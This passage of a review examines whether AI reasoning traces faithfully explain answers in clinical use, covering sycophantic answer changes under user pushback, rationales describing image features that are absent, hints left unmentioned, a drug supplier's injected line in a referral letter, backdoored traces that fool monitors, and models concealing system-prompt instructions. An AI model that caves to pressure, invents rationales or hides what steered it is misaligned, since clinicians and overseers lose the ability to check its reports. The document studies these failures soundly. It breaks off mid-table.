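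The abstract reports a fall of up to 80%, but that is for a small model with 8 billion parameters; Gemini's largest fall was 38%. Both figures also come from harmonic means, which a single very low score can drag down. The ordinary means of the same scores fall by about 45% for the small model and 29% for Gemini. It is also unclear whether the look-alike texts were irrelevant. A language model wrote them from the questions, and the researchers removed any that helped to solve the problem, but this would not remove texts containing plausible falsehoods. The random documents are a cleaner test, and they still lowered Gemini's accuracy on hard science questions from 84.4% to 72.0%. A clinician who pastes a whole patient file into a chat window adds far more unrelated text than this test did.

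Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model both for answering correctly and for picking out the useful information in its reasoning trace. Its average score on the look-alike texts rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only correct answers produced most of that gain, raising the score to 31.5.

### A user who pushes back

A clinician who doubts a model's answer is likely to reply to it. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested how models respond when a user challenges an answer without giving a reason. They gave nine reasoning models, current around the start of 2026, 700 multiple-choice questions across 39 subjects, eight of them in medicine and health. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers sent it eight challenges in random order. These included "Are you sure?", insults, expressions of hurt feelings, and claims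 that an expert or most people disagreed. Two named a specific wrong answer.

Readers can use their published counts to approximate robust accuracy, the share of all 700 questions that a model answered correctly at first and through all eight challenges.

| Model | Right at first | Of those, changed at least once | Right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 4.8% | 84.4% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 6.5% | 79.7% |
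| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 14.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 5.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 16.1% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 20.3% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 13.2% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.9% | 40.4% | 54.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 52.3% | 45.3% |

Claude 4.5 scored highest on the original questions and lowest under pressure. Its changes of answer were often temporary, and averaged over the eight rounds it was right 86.3% of the time on questions it had first answered correctly. But a clinician who stops reading after a wrong reply would not see a later correction.

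Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are more robust than GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, because eight of the nine scored higher on a measure called position-weighted consistency. The measure weights each response less than half as much as the one before, so one early failure lowers the score more than failures in all the later rounds combined. By this measure DeepSeek R1 is slightly better than GPT-4o, although its average accuracy over the eight rounds is lower, at 89.9% against 91.3%. R1's accuracy fell from 98.3% in the first round to 86.3% in the eighth, so which of the two models is more robust depends on how long the user keeps arguing.

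The researchers also read the reasoning behind changed answers and sorted the failures into five types.

| Failure type | What precedes or marks it | Cases | Cases per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-doubt | "Are you sure?" or plain disagreement | 338 | 169 |
| Social conformity | Claimed expertise, claimed consensus, or false agreement on a wrong answer | 337 | 112 |
| Emotional susceptibility | Hurt feelings or rudeness | 278 | 139 |
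| Suggestion hijacking | The user proposes a wrong answer | 155 | 155 |
| Reasoning fatigue | Answers that swing back and forth or collapse in late rounds | 239 | n/a |

They stress that self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures, but this is partly because those categories cover two and three of the eight messages respectively, while suggestion hijacking covers one. Proposing a wrong answer caused more failures than the average message appealing to authority or consensus. Reasoning fatigue is a doubtful explanation, because for all nine models its count equals the number of conversations in which the answer swung back and forth. It seems to be another name for the same behaviour.

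In one of their examples, Grok-4.1 correctly names the skin as the body's largest organ, then switches to the liver when the user suggests it, explaining that the liver is the largest internal organ. The explanation is true but answers a different question. A reader who doesn't compare the reply with the original question may take it for a thoughtful correction.

The system's confidence was a weak indicator of whether its answers were right. In an analysis that seems to cover only GPT-5.1, confidence averaged 93.5% and barely varied. A right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

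None of the eight messages is neutral, so the counts include some changes that would have happened if the user had just asked again. Li and colleagues also challenged only correct answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Such a model would be dangerous in a clinic, where an objection may be right. For example, if the clinician replies that the patient has had a severe reaction to atorvastatin, the recommendation should change. A fuller test would also challenge wrong answers with good objections and report how often the model changes its answer in each case, for the same reason that researchers report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance for people.

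### Right answers with unsound rationales

Li and colleagues read a model's reasons only when its answer changed. Two other groups examined the reasons behind answers that stayed right.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied models that answer questions about images, such as which way an object faces. Giving the models either a false caption or a false opening to their own reasoning trace substantially lowered accuracy. Adding "but I could be wrong" to a false caption recovered some of the loss, and adding a similar disclaimer to a true caption reduced its benefit, which suggests that the models relied more on the text than on the image.

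The researchers then used a second language model to judge whether each trace's conclusion matched the final answer. With the false opening in place, many correct answers followed traces that reached a different conclusion. The models whose accuracy held up best also had the most mismatches, and these models produced mismatches even on unaltered questions. Three judge models all agreed on more than 92% of the traces in the first two datasets listed, so the mismatches are unlikely to be an artifact of using one particular judge.

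Zhao and colleagues call this matching "faithfulness", but they acknowledge that it does not test whether the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Other researchers study that question by planting hints. Matching does not fully test soundness either, because a trace can reach the right option by relying on a made-up object and still count as consistent. But a mismatch does make a rationale unsound, since reasons that lead to one option cannot support another.

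The mismatches probably come from training. Developers trained these models by reinforcement, rewarding right answers whether or not the trace agreed with them. In training runs by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy rose while agreement between trace and answer declined. Directly rewarding agreement restored it, but combining that reward with practice on misleading examples made training unstable. Commercial models had the same weaknesses in milder form, and their traces often included a statement that the added text was misleading.

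The most extensive evidence in medicine comes from *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models on multiple-choice questions that pair a short case with a scan, photograph or other image. Some of the tests removed the image and left the question unchanged. On 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. Many of those cases may be solvable from the text, so the researchers selected 175 that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it, when guessing would give 20%. It may have beaten chance because it had seen some of the questions in training, or had learned which diagnoses tend to be correct when they appear alongside certain others. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it usually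 declined to answer, a more cautious response that the benchmark scored as incorrect.

For 40 questions, the researchers replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read, so the drop doesn't prove that the model was repeating memorised answers.

Reordering the options had less effect than the paper's abstract suggests. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of 10 questions out of 175. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. Either change could be due to chance. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers, because it stays the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

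Gu and colleagues then read the models' explanations. They found right answers accompanied by descriptions of features that were not in the image, and in some cases there was no image. When a model misread an image at the start, its later reasoning tended to build on the error. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except the smaller o4-mini. Because the audit was qualitative, it shows that leading models of 2025 gave right answers with invented reasons, but not how often. Some of the published examples are post-hoc explanations that the researchers requested from GPT-5.

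Such a case can pass a benchmark and still do harm. Suppose a clinician attaches a chest X-ray to her question and doesn't notice that the upload failed. The system infers pneumonia from the cough and fever in her notes and happens to be right, but its rationale describes a shadow in the lower left lung. The case counts as a success on the benchmark because the diagnosis is correct, and under the decision-accuracy formula because she prescribes the right antibiotic. But she may copy the shadow into the patient's record, where the next doctor will look for it on a follow-up scan. She also now believes that the system reads X-rays well, and may rely on it for a patient whose notes don't suggest the diagnosis. If the system had said that it could not see an image, she would have quickly found the failed upload.

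### Rationales as a sign of an altered image

The false description in the X-ray example hides a problem with the input, but under other conditions a false description can expose one. In *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) altered pictures in ways that people would not notice but that led three early image-and-text models to wrong answers. One model mistook a panda for a bison, and its rationale described "a black and white photograph of a bison". This description showed that the error arose because the model had treated the animal's markings as a property of the photograph.

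When a manipulation targeted only the final answer and succeeded, the rationale still changed in 84% of cases for the model OpenFlamingo, 98% for LLaVA and 100% for MiniGPT4. Some of those changes may not alert a reader, because a rationale can change in trivial ways.

Anyone who can see the panda already knows that "bison" is wrong, so the rationale adds nothing. A rationale is more useful when a person can't judge the answer but can judge a step leading to it. For example, a general practitioner may be unable to confirm a rare lung disease from an X-ray but may notice that the rationale places a large mass on a side where the image shows none.

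Writing out reasons also made the models somewhat harder to mislead. On science questions, the altered images reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 1.1% when it answered directly and to 57.0% when it reasoned first. The comparison favors reasoning because Wang and colleagues used only questions that the models had answered correctly with reasoning. Before any manipulation, LLaVA scored 100% on these questions with reasoning and 83.2% without it, but this difference is too small to explain the gap after the images were altered. When the researchers altered images to make the model skip its rationale, its accuracy dropped to 22.4%, and readers no longer had a rationale in which they might have spotted the error. A missing rationale could itself be a warning, but they report that a simple check for this produced too many false alarms because easy images need no reasoning.

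Later models can examine an image in several steps, for example by enlarging part of it, but the little evidence available suggests that looking again may not correct an initial mistake. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a case in which a barely visible change misled a model, and its internal zooming and highlighting did not recover the evidence. That model reasons largely in internal numerical states rather than words, so a user would also have less to inspect. For ordinary perception errors, *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) similarly concludes that a model that cannot perceive something properly is unlikely to find it by looking again.

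The rationale also becomes unreliable once a manipulator takes it into account. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) considers a tampered model whose reasoning chain appears, to both users and automated monitors, to justify the wrong answer. Even when a trace contains a warning, as in the commercial models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the user may see only a summary that omits it.

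### The missing reader

These tests estimate $p$ on altered questions, and some of them reveal unsound rationales. They involve no human decisions, so they provide no values for $a_c$, $a_w$, $h_c$ or $h_w$. A defect in a rationale can therefore count against a system in a test and still improve the decisions people make with the system.

The mismatches between trace and answer that Zhao and colleagues found could help a clinician if they make her more careful. In the earlier example, the clinician with a persuasive rationale adopted 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so she prescribed correctly in 96% of the cases where the system was right and 10% of those where it was wrong. Suppose that when she sees a contradiction, she adopts only 50% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. She would then prescribe correctly in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of the cases where the system is right and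 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of those where it is wrong. She loses 16 points on right answers and gains 25 on wrong ones, so contradictions help her if more than about 39% of the answers that carry them are wrong.

A perturbation test that cross-tabulates answers and rationales can measure that percentage. It cannot measure the adoption rates, which depend on whether she notices the contradiction, and only experiments with readers can measure that. If she misses the contradiction, it doesn't affect her decision, even if a judge model instructed to look for it detects it easily.

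## Tests of whether the stated reasons match what drove the answer

A clinician can notice a contradiction or an invented X-ray finding in a rationale, but not an influence that the rationale leaves out. Suppose the referral letter for the lipid patient contains a line, planted by a drug supplier, claiming that the hospital's lipid clinic prefers fenofibrate. The system reads the letter and recommends fenofibrate. Its rationale discusses only the man's high triglycerides, and every statement in it is true. If the rationale had mentioned the clinic's supposed preference, the clinician could have phoned the clinic to check.

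Researchers can't directly observe why a model gave an answer, so they set up cases in which they already know something about the cause and check whether the model's stated reasons agree with it.

### Planting a hint

The most common test adds a hint to the question. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2024 paper, credits Turpin and colleagues with showing in 2023 that models use a chain of thought to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the question. Later versions of the test follow four steps.

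1. Ask the plain question and record the answer, say atorvastatin.
2. Ask it again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is fenofibrate."
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the rationale for the new answer mentions the hint.

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{hint-changed answers whose rationale mentions the hint}}{\text{all hint-changed answers}}$$

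If a hint changes a model's answers to 40 of 200 questions, and its rationales mention the hint in 28 of those 40 cases, the mention rate is 28/40, or 70%. The other 160 questions don't count because the hint didn't change those answers, so there was no influence to mention.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Hints written as text changed 10,276 answers. A judge model classified the reasoning trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not acknowledge hints noticeably more often. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the traces without any to a panel of three judge models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The two methods' results differed most for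 hints that apply social pressure.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, judge model | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in a metadata tag | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

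The professor's opinion is among the least acknowledged hints by one method and the most acknowledged by the other. The judge model assessed whether the trace depended on the hint, whereas the phrase search accepted any mention. A trace might mention that a professor favours fenofibrate but base the case for the drug entirely on the triglycerides, and the two methods could score that trace differently. Even a bare mention is useful to the clinician, because it tells her that the input contains a drug recommendation.

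Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young describes the ranking of the models as stable across the two. The absolute rates also differ between studies. For DeepSeek R1, Young found 74.8%, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39% with less explicit hints.

The final answer a user sees may reveal much less than the reasoning trace. In a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

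### Which hints go unmentioned

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower rate from 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. But this figure counts every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. In one published example, a model correctly explains what GDP stands for without mentioning a tag that marks a wrong option as verified, but the tag did not influence its answer.

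In Mehta's main experiment, the model followed the hint in 1,281 answers and acknowledged it in 899 of them (70%). In some of those trials, the model was explicitly told to report hints and always did, so the rate without that instruction must be lower.

The abstract also says that models follow hints about user preferences most often and report them least. The results support only the first claim. Models chose the option favoured by "a user who is usually correct" in 45.5% of trials, the highest rate among the seven hint types, though an appeal to a textbook was close behind at 40.9%. They mentioned the user's view in 43.6% of trials, more often than three of the other six hint types. These percentages again include trials in which the hint had no effect.

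One remedy is to ask the system to report anything that might be steering it. When Mehta told models that someone was monitoring their reasoning, the rate at which they reported hints rose only from 20.7% to 21.8%. Explicitly telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100% in the main experiment, but it also produced apparent reports of hints in 68.2% of 220 questions that contained no hints. That false-alarm rate is doubtful because the detector searched for words such as "hint" and would count "I see no hints here" as a report.

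The effect on the answers is harder to dismiss. In a separate comparison, the instruction to look for hints lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta did not pair the questions across conditions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of this. Still, a clinician who adds "tell me if anything in the letter influenced you" to her question could make the model more likely to follow the planted line.

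Models may mention helpful hints less often than harmful ones. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave DeepSeek R1 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in under 2%. A model that solves a puzzle unaided has little reason to mention a hint that agrees with its answer, so the low figure alone is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. But R1 also rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, which suggests that the hint affected its work without being mentioned. A clinician could then credit a system with solving a case when it had partly copied the answer from a colleague's note.

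Studies also disagree about which kinds of hint are most likely to go unmentioned. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged leaked answers in 1–3% of cases and a user's opinion in 17–47%. In Young's study, as scored by a judge model, stolen answer keys were acknowledged more often than a professor's opinion. The results seem to depend too much on the hint's wording and the choice of model for anyone to say which kinds are generally safe or dangerous.

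### Asking a question and its reverse

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for influences that models left out of their stated reasons, without adding any to the prompts. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where giving the same answer to both is contradictory.

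In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was first asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second. Each rationale looks acceptable alone, but together they suggest that the answers were affected by a tendency to say no, which the model mentioned in neither rationale.

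The full test used 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with ten responses to each question. The researchers flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The version it usually got wrong was the one where the correct answer went against that lean.

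GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of flagged pairs, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude's rate rose slightly with a larger reasoning allowance, because it invented grounds for a yes or no on some questions it had previously declined to answer.

These rates depend on how carefully ambiguous questions are filtered out. Earlier versions of the dataset, which had more of them, gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. That is more than the flagged rate of several models, so ambiguity could explain some of the lowest results. The cause of the contradictions is also uncertain. Rewording a question may make a model recall different facts, and honest reasoning from those facts could then produce contradictory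 answers. In about half of the flagged pairs for a typical model, the facts changed but the style of argument did not. In about 18%, only the argument changed, which different recall cannot explain.

The clinician could run a version of this test herself by asking, in separate conversations, whether atorvastatin is better than fenofibrate for this patient and whether fenofibrate is better than atorvastatin. If the system confidently answered yes to both, she would have reason to trust neither rationale. But consistent answers would not rule out the influence of the planted letter, which could push both answers towards fenofibrate.

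*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a related test in which the tester changes the factor that a chain of thought presents as decisive and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. For example, if a model recommends fenofibrate and gives triglycerides of 5.9 as the deciding factor, the tester lowers the value to 1.5 and asks again. If the model still recommends fenofibrate, it had some other reason for the recommendation.

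### Cutting or corrupting the trace

The tests described so far change the question. Others keep the question the same and edit the trace, which is possible because a model can continue from any text, including text that has been altered. Lanham and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, and *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian research institute Amii, describes how it works.

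For the lipid patient, a tester might delete the second half of the trace and make the model answer without further reasoning, or insert a false step, such as "the patient has had a severe reaction to statins", and let the model continue. If the model relies on the trace to reach its answer, either change should often affect that answer.

According to Amii, the effect of altering the reasoning trace depended on the difficulty of the benchmark. On hard benchmarks, removing text or inserting mistakes greatly reduced accuracy, especially when the mistake came early. On easy ones, accuracy changed very little even when the researchers removed the entire trace, so the model could evidently answer those questions without writing anything first.

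According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), cutting the trace shows whether the model needs it, while inserting an error shows whether the trace constrains what comes next. If the answer does not change after an error is inserted, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the text or may have detected the error and worked around it without mentioning it.

If the answer does change, that shows only that the text affected it. Suppose the planted letter leads the model to write a one-sided paragraph about triglycerides, and that paragraph leads it to choose fenofibrate. Deleting the paragraph could change the answer, so the trace could pass the test even though it never mentions the letter.

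### Inserting text and asking about it

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, edited models' reasoning traces and then asked the models about their answers. They chose 50 requests for lists that nearly always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They began the model's trace with a reason to leave him out, as if the model had written it. The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name). They then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

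| Model | Item included, no insertion | Included, extreme reason | Included, plausible reason | Extreme reason disclosed | Plausible reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the lists, so a reasoning trace can drive an answer. The models' later explanations usually gave other reasons, such as wanting to cover diverse fields. The abstract's figure of over 90% non-disclosure is an average for the extreme inserted reasons, but Qwen3-235B disclosed most of the plausible ones.

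The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher. Hao and colleagues report asking the follow-up question after all 30,000 altered traces, including those where the item had stayed on the list. DeepSeek R1 kept the item in 43.6% of lists after a plausible reason, and the question didn't apply to those lists. If none of those replies counted as disclosure, the rate among lists that omitted the item was about 63% rather than 35%. The same correction for R1's extreme reasons gives only 7%, so the main result still holds.

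When the clinician asks "why not rosuvastatin?", she may get the same kind of reply, which can leave out a reason that clearly appears in the trace. If the product hides the trace, she cannot find that reason.

The source of an instruction may also affect whether the explanation mentions it. In a case study, Hao and colleagues tried to make DeepSeek R1 omit Abraham Lincoln from a list of important presidents. When they put the instruction in the user's message, the model's answer attributed the omission to the user's request. When they put it in the system prompt, where an operator gives standing instructions that users do not normally see, the answer cited historical criteria instead. A supplier who controlled a clinical tool's system prompt could benefit from having its instructions concealed in this way. However, the study tested only one question on one model, and the system prompt described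 the trace as private, which may have discouraged disclosure.

### Whether hint tests settle the matter

A low acknowledgement rate might mean that traces misreport the model's reasoning, or only that they are incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have confused the two. Any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a model, so the omission of a hint from a trace does not prove that the stated reasons were irrelevant.

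In every setting, the hint test classified at least 80% of the traces from three small models as unfaithful. Two other tests were then applied to those traces. The first replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the traces, and for up to 60% with one model. The second retrained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed when it answered without the trace. For one model, at least half of the traces this test could be used on contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

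These results show that a trace can omit the hint and still contribute to the answer. This is of limited help to someone deciding whether to act. The paragraph on triglycerides may be part of how the planted letter led to fenofibrate, but the clinician still can't see the letter's influence.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces per question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this rate reached nearly 90% for one model after 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that much of the missing information was merely left out of individual traces. Some of the rise comes simply from sampling more traces. If each trace had an independent 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 81% of the time. The difference between hints is more informative, because extra attempts barely raised the rate when the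 hint was a metadata tag or a visual marker. In any case, the clinician normally reads only one rationale.

Hint tests check for only one cue, which the researchers already know about, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes. Its experiments changed ordinary prompts, with no planted hint, and observed how the model's behaviour responded. They found reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B that omitted important parts of the decision. A high score on a hint test therefore doesn't rule out other unreported influences. Training a model to mention hints might not fix this, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that improvements on one faithfulness test may not carry over to another.

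Hint tests show that a rationale can omit something that changed the answer, and that this happens often enough to matter. They do not give a single rate of unfaithfulness for a model, much less for reasoning systems in general.

### The dispute over whether traces explain

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that users should not treat reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer, as explanations. They say this text helps the model produce a better answer, and that any resemblance to human reasoning may be accidental.

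Their main evidence comes from models trained on mazes together with traces, which are records of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved them. Because A* follows strict rules, a program could check every trace the models produced. The validity of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the solution. Models trained on traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace described the wrong maze, did as well as those trained on correct traces, or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces, which suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern and did not need the traces to make sense.

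The opposing view is that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) attributes this observation to Emmons and colleagues and to Von Arx. On this view, a model that cannot do a long calculation in one go has to write down intermediate results, which a reader can inspect. The trace-cutting experiments fit this, since removing the text did the most damage on hard questions.

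The maze experiments count against a strong version of that view, because the swapped traces improved the models' answers even though a reader could learn nothing about the maze from them. But those models had learned from scrambled records. Commercial models learn first from human writing, in which words such as "therefore" usually connect related statements, and this may keep their traces readable. The experiments show that useful text can be meaningless, but not how often this happens in the traces of commercial models. They also test whether a trace is valid, which is closer to soundness than to faithfulness.

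How far a clinician can rely on a model's stated reasons depends largely on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to answer her question. A model can probably choose among five familiar drugs without writing anything, particularly if it has seen the exam question before, so its stated reasons may differ from what caused its answer. Calculating a dose from the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs may require written steps, which she can check against a formula. If so, written reasoning is least reliable as an explanation for quick judgements, which may be the ones people most often want explained.

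Arcuschin and colleagues consider most traces faithful, but recommend using them to discount bad answers, not to certify good ones. This recommendation does not require settling the dispute. However, Kambhampati and colleagues found many correct answers after incorrect traces in question-answering tasks, so a visible error is a reason to check an answer but does not prove it wrong.

### Omitted influences and manipulation

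How useful rationales are for detecting manipulation depends on how much a reader can learn when a rationale doesn't mention planted text. Suppose planted text has changed the answer in 1% of cases, and rationales never mention planted text that isn't there. If rationales mention the planted text in 70% of the cases where it changed the answer, the chance of manipulation given a rationale that doesn't mention any is 0.3%, down from 1%. If they mention it in 29% of those cases, roughly Young's figure for final answers, the chance falls only to 0.7%.

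A manipulator can try many wordings on the same model and keep one that changes the answer but rarely appears in the rationale. If rationales mention it 10% of the time, a rationale that omits it leaves the chance at 0.9%. The clinician's rate of adopting wrong answers, $a_w$ in the decision-accuracy formula, then stays about the same as without the rationale, or rises if the remaining reasons are persuasive. She can still catch the error from her own knowledge of lipid drugs, but the rationale will not direct her to the letter.

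Readers can sometimes miss what drove an answer even when the trace shows it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models reported source documents faithfully. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces on one set of sources, the model argued that the document was misinformation before departing from it in the answer. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the document with no sign of this in the trace. A reader who didn't know the original instruction might see only responsible caution in Claude's trace. If a hospital had asked for a faithful summary of its own guideline, the clinician could receive the model's views on treatment presented as the guideline.

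The newest models in these experiments date from early 2026, and the results may not hold for later ones. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

A more direct way to find a hidden influence is to remove its possible source. The clinician can run the case several times with the referral letter and several times without it. If removing the letter regularly changes the recommendation from fenofibrate to atorvastatin, the letter mattered, whether or not any rationale mentions it. She then has to judge whether it mattered for a good reason, since a genuine letter may contain facts that should change the prescription. Only people with the necessary access can run the same test on a system prompt she can't see or on someone's retraining of the model.

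## Experiments on how rationales change people's decisions

People who use an accurate AI system can still make poor decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Given a set of medical scenarios directly, three language models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models for the same scenarios did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

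### From the model's score to the user's answer

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios for the experiment. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

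On their own, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, but their users did so less than 44.2% of the time. Participants without a model, most of whom searched the internet or used their own knowledge, chose the right course of action about as often as users did, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of users.

Much of the loss came before users had any advice to weigh. A relevant condition came up in only about 69% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when the model read the whole scenario. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, and a model told one to seek emergency care and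 the other to lie down in a dark room.

The rest of the loss came after the model had made a useful suggestion. In at least a third of all cases, a relevant condition appeared in the conversation but not in the participant's answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better at telling good suggestions from bad ones than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

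The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat. A response counted as correct if it contained any condition on the doctors' list, which favours whoever lists more possibilities, and participants listed few. The three models are also old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a developer could not have predicted the results from the usual tests. The models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely uncorrelated with how their users did. Simulated users, played by a language model, scored better than the real participants, and their scores were only weakly related to the real ones.

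The Oxford experiment measured the effect of a whole conversation, so it cannot separate the influence of the models' reasons from that of their answers. To separate the two, researchers have to keep the answers the same and add or remove the reasons.

### The same advice with and without reasons

The experiment by Khanna and colleagues that supplied the lipid case involved 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years. Each student answered 15 prescription questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each question, the student divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. The payment rule paid students most for reporting honest probabilities. About half the students saw only the advice, and the others also saw a paragraph of reasons.

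GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of the question bank, while the students scored 61.7% on a preliminary test. In the main results, "accuracy" means the final probability that students assigned to the right drug. The reasons raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. Because the advice was usually right, the reasons raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall.

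Even with reasons, the students did slightly worse than the system. The best of the four experimental groups averaged 72.1%, while a student who always put all 100 points on GPT-4o's first choice would have averaged about 73%.

The reasons mattered most when the system's advice differed from the student's first choice. Among students who first chose the wrong drug and then saw right advice, reasons raised the probability they gave the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%. Among those who first chose the right drug and then saw wrong advice, reasons lowered that probability from 35.7% to 21.3%. When the first choice and the advice were both right, the reasons had almost no effect.

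The reasons also made students surer of wrong answers. Khanna and colleagues measured confidence as the sum of the squares of the five probabilities, which is 1 if a student puts all the probability on one drug and 0.2 if she spreads it evenly. After wrong advice, confidence averaged 0.840 without reasons and 0.886 with them. A clinician who is surer of the wrong drug has less cause to look it up or ask a colleague, though students in the experiment could not do either.

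### Showing the system's uncertainty

Khanna and colleagues tested whether showing how unsure the system is would limit the harm. They gave some students a single recommended drug and others two drugs with probabilities, such as "70% atorvastatin, 30% fenofibrate".

| Advice shown | AI right, no reasons | AI right, reasons | AI wrong, no reasons | AI wrong, reasons |
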